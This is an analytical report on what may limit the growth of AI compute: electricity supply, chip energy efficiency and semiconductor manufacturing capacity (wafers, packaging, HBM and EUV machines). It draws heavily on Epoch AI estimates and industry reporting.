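The ceiling may be further away than the conversion from 4-bit to 16-bit arithmetic suggests. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, actual chips roughly double their speed when the numbers halve in length, so going from 16 bits to 4 makes them about four times faster rather than sixteen. Measured in 4-bit arithmetic, an H100-class chip would be more than 800 times below the ceiling. But the model may also overstate the room for improvement, because it takes its wire lengths from the arithmetic unit alone. Ho and colleagues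 note that fetching one bit from external memory takes about 5 picojoules, over thirty times the energy of a 16-bit operation, and AI chips fetch data constantly. Designers may run out of ways to cut the energy used to fetch data well before the arithmetic reaches its limit.

The estimated ceiling applies only to conventional chips, not to analogue or optical computing, processors that compute inside their memory, or reversible circuits, which recover the energy that ordinary transistors lose as heat.

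### How fast power has grown

The power record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, but the sites now under construction would not keep up that pace. The largest that Epoch AI expects, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should have 2,263 megawatts of IT power when it is finished in the second quarter of 2028. Continuing the trend from New Carlisle would require about 3,600 megawatts by then, so present plans amount to a doubling every 16 months. However, Epoch AI counts only sites where construction has started, and a larger site could still open late in 2028. The biggest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, and Epoch AI says reaching one gigawatt takes between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction.

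The power used by training runs has risen similarly. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 drew 19 megawatts and training Grok 3, released two years later, drew 110. Grok 3 used 17 times as much compute on about six times the power, because its chips were more efficient and each did more work over the course of the run. Power rose mostly because the runs used more chips, since the power each chip draws has grown by only a few percent a year. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by EPRI (the American power industry's research institute) and Epoch AI, extended the trend to 2030. According to Modern Power Systems' summary, it forecast that a single leading run would draw more than 4 gigawatts.

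The same report put total AI capacity in the United States at about 5 gigawatts in 2025 and forecast more than 50 by 2030, growth of 1.6× a year. Anthropic expected the country to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. The 2025 figure now looks too low, because Epoch AI later estimated worldwide capacity at 30 gigawatts at the end of that year. That would give the United States only a sixth of the total, although most of the large sites Epoch AI tracks are American.

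Chip sales give another estimate of how fast AI's power demand is growing. The compute of AI chips sold has grown about 2.5× a year while their energy efficiency has improved 1.34× a year, so the power needed for each year's chips has risen nearly 1.9× a year. Growth like that cannot last long. If AI's total power doubled every year from 30 gigawatts, it would reach 960 gigawatts by the end of 2030, eleven times the highest demand ever recorded on Texas's main grid. At 1.5× a year it would reach about 230 gigawatts, still nearly three times the Texas record.

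### Why some see power as the hard limit

The strongest evidence is how long it takes to add power. A developer can build a data centre in a year or two, but the median wait for American power plants that connected in 2023 was 55 months, up from under 20 months in 2005, according to Works in Progress. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the delay in permitting new transmission lines and connecting plants at ten years. American utilities have little recent experience of expanding quickly because demand grew by less than 1% a year for two decades. The Center for Strategic and International Studies warned of a "severe near-term supply crunch" in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (2025).

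ERCOT, the grid operator that supplies 90% of Texas's electricity, expects a shortage in the summer of 2028. PJM, the country's largest grid, failed to buy enough future capacity in 2025, and its suppliers paid $14.7 billion at auction, up from $2.2 billion a year earlier. Data centres also have to compete with other new users for power. They account for about half of the growth in American demand, the grid expert Gramlich told Fortune (2026), and electric vehicles, heating and factories account for the other half. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Fortune that access to power was probably the leading bottleneck for American data centres, or at least among the top five.

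Oracle's Larry Ellison said in 2025 that the data center site in Abilene, Texas, could grow to 20 buildings, but The Information reported that the state's grid could supply only eight until new transmission lines were built several years later. Transformers were so hard to get that OpenAI staff almost considered assembling their own. By September 2026, projects faced obstacles beyond the grid. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, reported that shortages of skilled labour and equipment, along with local opposition, threatened even projects backed by large technology companies.

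### Why others think developers can buy it

However, electricity is a small share of the cost of AI. In Epoch AI's cost model, tripling the price of power would raise the cost of running a one-gigawatt site by only 14%. Generators and turbines are also a small part of the cost of building a site, so paying double for them would barely change a developer's budget. A developer with $30 billion of hardware to install has good reason to pay a very high price for power that arrives a year sooner.

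xAI did this in Memphis. When Colossus opened in 2024 it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines on the site and planned to keep them for emergencies once the grid connection was ready. According to Works in Progress, 62% of data centres are considering off-grid power. IFP considers such generation the most viable route in the near term and expects on-site gas turbines to provide hundreds of megawatts. Developers have other ways round a weak grid. Epoch AI described how a 10-gigawatt training run could spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts first. They can also build abroad. OpenAI's planned site in the United Arab Emirates should have 2 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. In China, the technology analyst Rui Ma found that AI companies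 treated electricity as a "solved problem", as Fortune (2025) reported.

Works in Progress argues that the United States has enough electricity and that the difficulty is connecting users to it. In Texas, 42% of generating capacity sat unused for half of 2024, because utilities build for a few hours of peak demand. Grids could connect new plants sooner if the plants agreed to shut down at those times. The connection queues also overstate demand. In October 2025, data centres in Texas were requesting 143.5 gigawatts, compared with the grid's record demand of 85.9, but developers file speculative and duplicate requests and have withdrawn 72% of all requests made since 2000. The National Center for Energy Analytics likewise judges that the country could technically expand gas production, pipelines and power plants fast enough, and names institutions and regulation as the main obstacles. Epoch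 AI took the same side in a December 2025 newsletter subtitled "Why power is less of a bottleneck than you think."

Suppliers have responded to the demand. Patel (2026), in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*, reported that the three leading turbine makers, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power, were expanding production, and that the Italian company Ansaldo had returned to the American market. GE Vernova's orders were still strong late in 2026 but growing more slowly, judging by Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders*. The slower growth could mean that demand has eased or that long waits have sent buyers elsewhere.

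The two camps disagree more about timing and scale than about physics. Developers have raised the power of the largest site 2.3× a year while the median plant waited over four years for a connection, which is good evidence that money can help them avoid the queue for one gigawatt at a time. It is weaker evidence that money could do the same for hundreds of gigawatts, because developers would then compete for the same turbines, transformers and electricians, and factories need years to expand. *The International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), lists energy among the bottlenecks that could plausibly slow AI progress before 2030.

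### Combining power and efficiency

If owners equip the same number of gigawatts with new chips every year, the compute they add each year grows as fast as chip efficiency. At Colossus 2's level of 1.1 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, ten gigawatts of new chips would add 11 million H100-equivalents in the first year. If efficiency grows 1.34× a year, ten gigawatts would add about 15 million in the second year and 20 million in the third.

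If owners keep replacing old chips at a steady pace, the compute they add each year grows as fast as chip efficiency, even with no new power. It grows slightly faster if they also add a constant number of gigawatts each year, because there are more old data halls to refit each year. Flat spending would lead to this second case even without a power shortage, since a dollar's worth of chips has drawn about the same number of watts from one generation to the next.

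Compute grows faster than chip efficiency only if the gigawatts added each year keep rising. The table multiplies several growth rates for those yearly additions by the lowest and highest recent estimates of growth in chip efficiency.

| Growth in gigawatts added per year | With efficiency at 1.29× | With efficiency at 1.40× |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.29× | 1.40× |
| 1.15× | 1.48× | 1.61× |
| 1.5× | 1.94× | 2.10× |
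| 2× | 2.58× | 2.80× |

It is easy to overstate the electricity limit by leaving out gains in efficiency. A calculator for Stanford's course MS&E 435 has default yearly growth rates of 45% for chips, 28% for memory bandwidth, 15% for energy and 35% for networking. It uses the lowest rate as the growth of the whole supply, so energy is the bottleneck, with "effective supply growth" of 15% a year. But the 15% is growth in power, while the 45% is growth in the chips' computing capacity. Once efficiency is included, 15% more power supports 48% to 61% more compute, and energy no longer has the lowest rate. The page is labeled a teaching toy and includes a warning that the inputs depend on one another, but it has no note about this mismatch.

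Over a long plateau, electricity could become the limit again because chip efficiency has a physical ceiling. Efficiency growth of 1.34× a year would take 26 years to match the 2,000-fold increase that Nesov calculated for 2022 to 2028. But Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that efficiency can rise only about 200-fold above the H100's, a limit chips would reach after 18 years. The remaining tenfold increase would require ten times as much electricity or a different kind of chip.

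## The case that chip manufacturing is the limit

Developers can get around a power shortage by installing gas turbines or building abroad, but they can't install accelerators that factories haven't made. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dylan Patel says Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months, while a chip factory, or fab, takes two to three years. Dylan Patel founded SemiAnalysis, the firm whose cost breakdown Nesov cites. He says Google asked TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, for more capacity in late 2025, and TSMC replied that it was sold out and could perhaps manage 5–10% more for 2026.

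People who see chips as the limit expect compute to grow in the long run only as fast as chipmakers and their suppliers expand, however much developers want to spend.

### From wafer to accelerator

An accelerator's processor dies are made on a logic wafer, a silicon disc 30 centimetres across that holds dozens of them. For each layer of the circuit, the fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a pattern onto it, and etches away or deposits material. TSMC's 3-nanometre (3 nm) process, which Nvidia uses for Rubin, needs about 70 such patterns per wafer. About 20 are so fine that they require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes and which cost $300–400 million each.

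SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of phones and computers. TSMC then mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side on one base, using a packaging process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents its data on chip components, the logic wafer leaves the fab about ten weeks before the designer sells the finished accelerator, and packaging begins about eight weeks before the sale. If the packaging fails, TSMC has to scrap both the processor and the memory.

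The memory takes more silicon than the processors. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin chips uses about 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic, 6,000 of 5 nm logic and 170,000 of DRAM. The DRAM figure is high partly because a wafer of HBM yields only about a quarter as many bits as a wafer of plain DRAM. Designers accept this because HBM is much faster. One stack of the newest type moves about 2.5 terabytes a second, while plain memory along the same stretch of the processor's edge would move at most 0.13 terabytes a second. With plain memory, the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data.

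### What AI used in 2025

Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of each component went to the four largest designers of AI accelerators: Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. It started from its own figures for quarterly chip sales and moved each chip's needs back to the weeks when the factories would have used them. It then added chips that the designers had made but not sold, such as the 600,000–700,000 Nvidia H20s that American export rules stranded in April 2025. For each model, it calculated

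logic wafers = accelerators ÷ (accelerators per wafer × share of dies that work × share of packages that work)

and it did similar sums for packaging and memory. To estimate the world's supply of logic wafers, it divided TSMC's revenue from its 3 nm and 5 nm processes by the price of a wafer, around $17,500–20,000, and scaled up the result because TSMC has roughly 90% of the market. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI used analysts' year-end estimates. It measured HBM in dollars, based on what the memory makers disclosed.

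In March 2026 Epoch AI reported that the four designers had used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. A later version put the shares at 87% for CoWoS, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic wafers. It also shortened the assumed lag for logic wafers from 16 weeks to 10.

| Component | Spending for AI chips, 2024 | 2025 | Growth | Four designers' share of supply, 2024 | 2025 |
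|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion | 2.3× | 7% | 10% |
| CoWoS packaging | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion | 2.1× | – | 87% |
| HBM | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion | 2.6× | 66% | 90% |

Other analysts' figures are close to these. JP Morgan put Nvidia's use of CoWoS in 2024 at 192,000 wafers, compared with Epoch AI's 187,000, and the market researcher TrendForce put Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 at 68%, compared with 69%. The weakest inputs are those that companies don't disclose, such as the proportion of dies that work and the size of the designers' inventories.

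AI chip designers are almost the only buyers of HBM and CoWoS packaging, so their share would be high even in a glut, and a share of 90% does not prove scarcity. The changes from quarter to quarter are better evidence. The four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the next, then 83–86% for the rest of 2025 as TSMC added lines. Their share of HBM rose from 64% at the end of 2024 to 97% a year later, by which time SK Hynix and Micron had sold all they could make. The figures for single quarters depend heavily on the assumed lags, but both series fit a shortage that moved from packaging to memory within a year.

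### Growth that comes from taking a larger share

AI's use of a component can grow because the world makes more of it or because AI takes a larger share. The HBM market grew 1.94×, from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. The four designers' share rose 1.36×, partly because the United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024. These two increases multiply to the 2.6× growth in the table. But the designers' share is now 90% and can rise only another 1.1×, so AI's supply of HBM can grow little faster than the memory makers' output.

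Packaging reached that point earlier. Analysts' estimates of TSMC's year-end CoWoS capacity show growth slowing as the base gets larger.

| End of year | Wafers per month | Growth over the year (midpoints) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6× |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9× |
| 2026 (forecast) | 90,000–110,000 | 1.4× |

If capacity rises evenly between these dates, TSMC could package about 645,000 wafers in 2025 and 1.02 million in 2026, or 1.6× as many. The compute of chips sold grew 2.7× in 2025 while spending on packaging grew 2.1×, so each dollar of packaging supported about 1.3× as much compute. With a similar gain in 2026, 1.6× as many wafers would provide about 2.1× as much compute. For compute to keep growing 2.5× a year, chipmakers would need more packaging capacity than analysts forecast, or bigger improvements in the chips.

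AI still uses a small part of the supply of logic wafers. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of that supply add up to about 2.5 million 3 nm and 5 nm wafers in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, or 1.5× as many. AI's share rose 1.4×, so its use of these wafers grew about 2.2×. In principle, AI chip designers could take ten times their 2025 share before they ran out. World output of these wafers was 30% higher in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. If output and AI's use both kept growing at these rates, AI accelerators would take half of the supply by late 2028 and all of it around the start of 2030.

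Patel thinks manufacturing capacity has already finished shifting from phones and PCs to AI chips, and notes that Nvidia has become the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. TSMC's accounts partly support him. High-performance computing brought in 68% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and smartphones 21%, according to Zheng's *TSMC's Quarterly Profit Hits a Record* (2026, in Chinese). If AI chips had taken over every phone wafer, the high-performance category would have grown by only about 31%, or a few months of growth at the 2025 rate.

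The two figures measure different things. TSMC's category includes processors for PCs and ordinary servers, and its revenue includes packaging. Epoch AI counted only the processor dies inside four companies' accelerators, so its 10% leaves out other chips in AI data centres, such as networking chips and central processors. The 10% is also a 2025 figure, and AI's use has risen since. The remaining room for growth is therefore well short of tenfold, but probably larger than Patel suggests.

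Memory makers have a similar reserve, because they can make HBM on wafers that would otherwise become memory for phones and PCs. Consumer devices still used more than half of all memory in early 2026, according to Patel, but AI buyers were outbidding device makers. DRAM had roughly tripled in price to about $12 a gigabyte, which added about $100 to the cost of an iPhone. SemiAnalysis expected phone makers to sell about 800 million phones in 2026 and 500–600 million in 2027, compared with 1.4 billion in earlier years. Most of the lost sales would be cheap phones with little memory, so halving phone sales would free much less than half of the memory phones use. A gigabyte of HBM also takes about as much wafer space as four gigabytes of plain DRAM.

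### More chips and better chips

According to Epoch AI's sales data, the compute of AI chips sold per quarter grew about 6× in a year, from roughly 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 in the last quarter of 2023. Nearly all of the increase came from Nvidia's first H100s. Growth then slowed to about 2.5× a year.

Epoch AI earlier estimated growth at 3.3× a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7× to 4.1×. It fitted a line to quarterly sales, although the headline refers to total available computing capacity, which could be read as the installed stock. The estimate is higher than 2.5× mainly because the line starts in 2022 and includes the 2023 surge. The 2.5× is the better guide to the next few years, since that surge started from a very small base. Over five years, sales would multiply by about 390 at 3.3× a year and by 98 at 2.5×.

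Growth in the installed stock lags growth in sales. The stock tripled to about 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025, so chipmakers must have sold about 13 million that year. If sales keep growing 2.5× a year, the stock will grow 2.7× in 2026, 2.6× in 2027, and close to 2.5× a year after that.

Growth in the compute Nvidia sold came first from more chips and then mostly from better ones. Between the third quarters of 2023 and 2024, its sales of H100-line chips rose 2.5-fold, from about 316,000 to 791,000, while the chips hardly changed. In the third quarter of 2025 it sold about 888,000 Blackwells, only 12% more chips than a year earlier, but each had 2.5 times the peak compute, so total peak compute was 2.8 times as high.

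Google's TPUs have recently increased in both number and power. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second, and the total compute of those shipments doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI reported in November. The average TPU shipped was therefore about 1.2 times as powerful as in the previous quarter.

However, an accelerator can be better simply because it contains more silicon. A Blackwell has two processor dies, each about the size of the H100's single die, and delivers only about 1.26 times as much compute per die. The B300, the newer Blackwell, has 288 gigabytes of HBM compared with the H100's 80, or 43% more per unit of peak compute. The earlier B200 has the same peak compute with 192 gigabytes, so when HBM is scarce, each B300 uses memory that could have gone into one and a half B200s.

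Nvidia plans to put four dies on one version of Rubin, which will make the number of accelerators an even worse measure of the load on the factories. If manufacturing is the limit, the relevant measures are compute per wafer and per gigabyte of memory, which have improved more slowly than compute per accelerator.

### What the manufacturers plan to build

On 15 October 2026, TSMC told investors that supply would be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to Park's *TSMC: No Sign of Slowing Chip Demand* (2026, in Korean). TSMC said it took its customers' finances, data-centre construction and power supplies into account when planning capacity, and had sent a team to the United States to check on power and construction there. It still found that demand exceeded supply.

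TSMC expects to spend $60–64 billion on plants and equipment in 2026. Analysts' forecasts for 2027 average $75 billion, and the bank UBS forecasts $90 billion, according to Zhang's *TSMC Earnings Call* (2026, in Chinese). TSMC plans 13 new plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad. An additional 3 nm plant in Tainan, Taiwan, should start production in the first half of 2028, and TSMC has moved up the opening of its second Arizona plant to the third quarter of 2027. It also expects to double its output of 2 nm chips, its newest generation, in 2027. TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, said he could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their forecasts.

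TSMC also said that its capacity had historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year. That figure is lower than the 30% growth in advanced wafers during 2025 because it covers all of TSMC's processes, including old ones that hardly expand. Advanced processes should keep growing faster than the total, since they will get most of the new capacity. But some of the 2025 growth came from 3 nm lines that were still building up their output, and a line can do that only once.

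Memory makers will take longer to catch up. They lost money in 2023 and built almost no new fabs for three to four years, according to Patel. They started building when prices recovered, but a fab takes two years, so he expected no meaningful new capacity until late 2027 or 2028. Until then they have to get more out of existing buildings, such as the fab in Taiwan that Micron bought from a company that made older types of chip. Patel considered clean rooms, the dust-free halls that hold the machines, the tightest constraint on fabs in 2026 and 2027, because the memory makers have nowhere to put new equipment.

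ASML has raised its expansion plans several times but still cannot meet demand. It had planned to increase capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). In October it said these increases would not meet customers' demand in either year and that it was considering expanding further (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). Some customers already wanted to secure machines for 2030 (Shilov, 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*).

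### The ceiling set by EUV machines

Patel expects EUV machines to become the main constraint by 2028 or 2029, once TSMC and the memory makers have built enough fab space for them. By his estimate, one gigawatt of Rubin chips requires 55,000 3 nm wafers with 20 EUV exposures each, or 1.1 million exposures. The 5 nm wafers and the memory bring the total to about 2 million. One machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs about 90% of the time, so it makes about 590,000 exposures a year. Producing a gigawatt of chips a year therefore requires about 3.5 machines.

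Fabs had 250–300 EUV machines when Patel spoke in March 2026. He estimated that ASML would make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030, even if its suppliers expand aggressively. Fabs would then have about 700 machines by the end of the decade, enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. Sam Altman of OpenAI has talked of adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about a quarter of that capacity.

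Patel put current additions at 20–30 gigawatts a year, measured at the servers. By his ratio, making these chips occupies between a fifth and a third of the EUV machines. To reach 200 gigawatts a year in four years, additions would have to grow 1.6× to 1.8× a year. The number of machines would only double in that time, so most of the growth would have to come from switching machines from chips for phones, PCs and everything else to AI chips.

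At the efficiency of Colossus 2, about 1.6 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt of server power, 200 gigawatts would be 320 million H100-equivalents, or 24 times what chipmakers sold in 2025. Sales could grow 1.9× a year until 2030 before reaching that level. If compute per gigawatt also improved 1.34× a year after 2026 and each gigawatt still needed 3.5 EUV machines, the ceiling would be about a billion H100-equivalents, and sales could grow 2.4× a year. That is almost the present rate, so EUV machines need not slow the growth of AI compute much before 2030 if AI chips can take EUV capacity from other chips.

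Growth would drop sharply once AI had taken all the machines. Adding 100 machines a year to 700 increases the total by 14%. The compute from each exposure might improve by 1.12× a year, the annual gain per die between the H100 and the B200, which used the same family of TSMC processes, or by as much as 1.34× if it kept pace with energy efficiency. Total output would then grow between 1.3× and 1.5× a year. Nesov's critic reached a similar figure by assuming 1.3× growth in production and 1.2× in efficiency.

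Patel's ceiling is based on one chip generation and one set of plans, and there are several reasons to think it is too low. ASML has already raised its plans. If the increases of 30% a year apply to EUV machines, it would make about 91 in 2027 and 118 in 2028, passing Patel's figure for 2030 two years early. If output then stayed constant, the world would have about 790 machines by the end of 2030, enough for 226 gigawatts a year. If output kept growing 30% a year, it would have about 900, enough for 260 gigawatts a year. The ceiling rises much less than ASML's output because most of the machines in use in 2030 will come from earlier years.

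Patel also left out improvements in the machines to keep the calculation simple. ASML is raising the power of its light source from 500 to 1,000 watts, which lets the machines expose wafers faster. The price of a machine has gone from $150 million for the first models to a projected $400 million in 2028, while capabilities have more than doubled. Memory makers hope to stack DRAM cells vertically by the end of the decade or soon after, which would greatly increase the bits produced per exposure.

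Dwarkesh Patel suggested another way around the limit: making AI chips in older 7 nm fabs, which need far fewer EUV machines or none. In 16-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip, is only about three times slower than a Blackwell, and part of that gap comes from better design rather than finer circuits. Dylan Patel answered that peak speed understates the difference. Large models run on many chips at once, and data moves far more slowly between chips than within one. Spreading a model over more, weaker chips therefore slows it down. He put the gap between Hopper (the H100's generation) and Blackwell at about 20-fold for running certain large models at a fixed speed, although Blackwell's peak speed is only two or three times higher. He still thought the industry might return to 7 nm if compute became valuable enough.

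China could add supply from outside ASML's supply chain. Patel expected that by 2030 China would make its own older types of lithography machines and have working EUV machines, though not in large numbers.

Money may not raise this limit quickly, which is the main difference from electricity. The 3.5 EUV machines needed for a gigawatt of AI compute cost about $1.2 billion, compared with about $50 billion for the gigawatt as a whole, so buyers could pay far more for them. But each machine contains about 18 multilayer mirrors, made mostly by the German company Zeiss, and parts from thousands of other suppliers, many with small, highly specialised workforces. Power has several substitutes, from ship engines to fuel cells, while EUV machines have none. Patel adds that companies in the supply chain remember earlier busts and tend to plan for less demand than their customers forecast. ASML's repeated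 increases suggest that this caution is fading, but they also show that record orders take at least a year or two to result in more machines.

### How one developer can outgrow world supply

A frontier developer's compute can grow faster than chip production as long as the developer takes a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI disclosed using 1.9 gigawatts of data centres, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 10–15% of the operating total. Anthropic probably had a little over a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data, partly because nobody knows exactly how long chips wait between sale and start-up.

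Even counting xAI and the frontier divisions of Google and Meta, the leading developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Google and Meta owned about a third of it, but they divided it among cloud customers, the systems that choose adverts and videos, and their frontier models. Smaller AI companies and cloud users running open-weight models, which anyone can download, used much of the rest.

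Epoch AI projects that two such developers could use about 80% of all AI compute within five years. The projection starts from a combined share of 20% and assumes that the developers' compute grows 4× a year while the world's grows 3×, so it depends heavily on the world's growth rate. Epoch AI based the 3× on growth in the world's stock of AI compute in 2025, but that growth should fall towards 2.5× a year if chip sales keep to their trend. At 2.5×, the same developers would reach 80% in about three years.

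The two companies seem to be moving at roughly that pace. OpenAI and Anthropic had about 3.3 gigawatts between them at the end of 2025, though the Anthropic figure is an internal OpenAI estimate. In March 2026 Patel expected each to have 5–6 gigawatts by the end of the year, and Epoch AI cited similar forecasts. Their combined power would then have grown 3.0× to 3.6×, and their compute somewhat more than 4× because of efficiency gains. If the world's stock of compute grew 2.7×, their share would rise in one year from 15–20% to roughly between a quarter and a little over a third. Broadcom has arranged financing with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone for more than 20 gigawatts of further capacity for the two companies by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

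The two developers' share of compute would probably stop growing well short of 100%, because other users will not give up all of theirs. Google and Meta, for example, need compute for their own products. If several frontier developers grow quickly at once, they will reach that limit sooner than two would.

After that, compute could grow 4× a year only if the world's chip output did too. Even with compute getting cheaper each year, buyers would have to more than double their spending annually. Epoch AI, which puts AI capital spending at perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, thinks such spending growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. Otherwise, the leading developers' compute would grow only as fast as chip factories expand and chips improve, and a developer could grow faster only by taking compute from a rival. Anthropic has already done this once, by agreeing to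 rent all of xAI's first Colossus and part of the second for up to $15 billion a year.

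## How far the three growth rates differ

The compute that buyers add each year has been growing about 2.5× a year. Writers who expect money, electricity or chip manufacturing to become the limit all predict slower growth, but they seem to disagree about how slow. Nesov assumes a flat budget and gets 1.4× a year, while his critic forecasts chip production and gets 1.56×. Much of this gap arises because writers who expect money to be the limit usually assume that spending stops growing, while those who expect a shortage of power or chips assume that utilities and factories keep expanding, only more slowly.

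### Frozen inputs and growing inputs

For each limit, the table assumes a frozen input, meaning that buyers spend the same amount, equip the same number of gigawatts or receive the same number of wafers every year. The efficiency gains come from the separate cases for money, electricity and chips.

| Limit | What happens to the input | Growth in compute added, per year | Years to double | Years to grow tenfold | Years to grow 2,000-fold |
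|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Frozen, lowest estimate | 1.30× | 2.6 | 8.8 | 29.0 |
| Money | Frozen, long-run estimate | 1.40× | 2.1 | 6.8 | 22.6 |
| Money | Frozen, 2023–2025 estimate | 1.49× | 1.7 | 5.8 | 19.1 |
| Money | Spending grows 1.1× | 1.54× | 1.6 | 5.3 | 17.6 |
| Power | Frozen | 1.34× | 2.4 | 7.9 | 26.0 |
| Power | Gigawatts grow 1.2× | 1.61× | 1.5 | 4.8 | 16.0 |
| Chips | Frozen number of wafers | 1.20× | 3.8 | 12.6 | 41.7 |
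| Chips | Frozen number of accelerators | 1.60× | 1.5 | 4.9 | 16.2 |
| Chips | Wafers grow 1.3× | 1.56× | 1.6 | 5.2 | 17.1 |
| None | Present trend in chip sales | 2.50× | 0.8 | 2.5 | 8.3 |

If money, power and wafers are all frozen, money allows the fastest growth and wafers the slowest. If all three are growing, the rates are between 1.54× and 1.61×, and the estimates are too rough to rank rates that close together.

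The result depends heavily on how fast each input grows, and the growth rates in the table are guesses. If wafer output grew only 1.14× a year, the rate to which EUV machines might limit it after 2030, the chip limit would allow compute to grow 1.37× a year. If developers could equip 1.5× as many gigawatts each year, the power limit would allow compute to grow 2× a year.

Over ten years, compute grows 29-fold at 1.4× a year, 85-fold at 1.56× and about 9,500-fold at 2.5×. The outcome therefore differs by a factor of three depending on whether money or chips set the rate, and by a factor of more than 100 depending on whether the boom ends.

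The highest estimate for a frozen budget, 1.49× a year, is based on three years of sales data and has some support from a longer comparison. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's GB300 with its 2016 P100. In 2025 dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much and is about 200 times as fast, which makes it 37 times as cost-effective. Over nine years, that is also 1.49× a year. But the P100 came out before Nvidia added tensor cores, so the comparison includes a large one-time gain.

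### Accelerators and wafers

A chip limit gives very different growth rates depending on whether the number of accelerators or the number of wafers is fixed. Suppose a factory's wafers yield 1,000 large processor dies a month. It could supply 1,000 H100s, which use one die each, or 500 B200s, which use two. The B200s would provide about 1,250 H100-equivalents, a 25% gain over the two years between the generations, or 1.12× a year. If the number of accelerators were fixed at 1,000 instead, the B200s would provide 2,500 H100-equivalents, or 1.58× a year, but they would need 2,000 dies.

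The longer record for accelerators is similar. Peak performance per chip has grown about 1.6× a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI. In the introduction to its hardware database, Epoch AI puts growth in the raw number of operations at about 20% a year and attributes further gains to tensor cores and shorter number formats. The remaining growth, 1.6 divided by 1.2, is about 1.33× a year. Over ten years that compounds to about 18-fold, the same as the speed-up from 32-bit to 4-bit arithmetic in the 2023 hardware study.

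Chip designers will therefore struggle to repeat the 1.60× in the table without putting more silicon in each accelerator, which uses more wafers. A fixed number of wafers better describes a factory limit, though 1.2× a year is uncertain too. That rate lies between the 1.12× in this example and the 1.34× trend in energy efficiency.

### Why money and power give similar rates

The rates for frozen money and frozen power are close because chips have improved at about the same pace per dollar and per watt. Dividing one by the other shows what this means:

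watts per dollar = compute per dollar ÷ compute per watt

Watts per dollar stay flat if compute per dollar and compute per watt grow equally fast. Epoch AI finds that watts per dollar have stayed roughly flat for AI chips. An H100 costs $26,000 and draws 700 watts, or 27 watts per $1,000. A Blackwell chip does the work of about 2.5 H100s and gives 1.76 times as much compute per dollar, so it costs about $37,000. It draws 1,000 watts, which is also 27 watts per $1,000.

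The pattern is the same for whole systems. The hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers grew 1.9× a year and their power 2.0×, both of which Epoch AI rounds to a doubling every year. Watts per dollar therefore rose about 5% a year, which is small compared with the uncertainty in either trend.

Even so, a small difference between the growth rates of price-performance and efficiency compounds over time. With the lowest published estimate for price-performance (1.30× a year) and the highest for efficiency (1.40×), watts per dollar would fall 7% a year. With the highest estimate for price-performance (1.49×) and the lowest for efficiency (1.29×), they would rise about 16% a year. After ten years, a developer with a flat budget could need about half as much power for each year's chips, or about four times as much.

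The ratio also depends on who makes the chip. Google's TPU v6e draws about 390 watts and costs Google roughly $4,100, judging by Epoch AI's price-performance figures, so it uses about 95 watts per $1,000. That is 3.5 times as much as the Nvidia chips, mainly because Google does not pay Nvidia's profit margin. Shifting spending from Nvidia's chips to in-house ones would therefore raise both power demand and compute per dollar.

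### Why the installed stock slows down later

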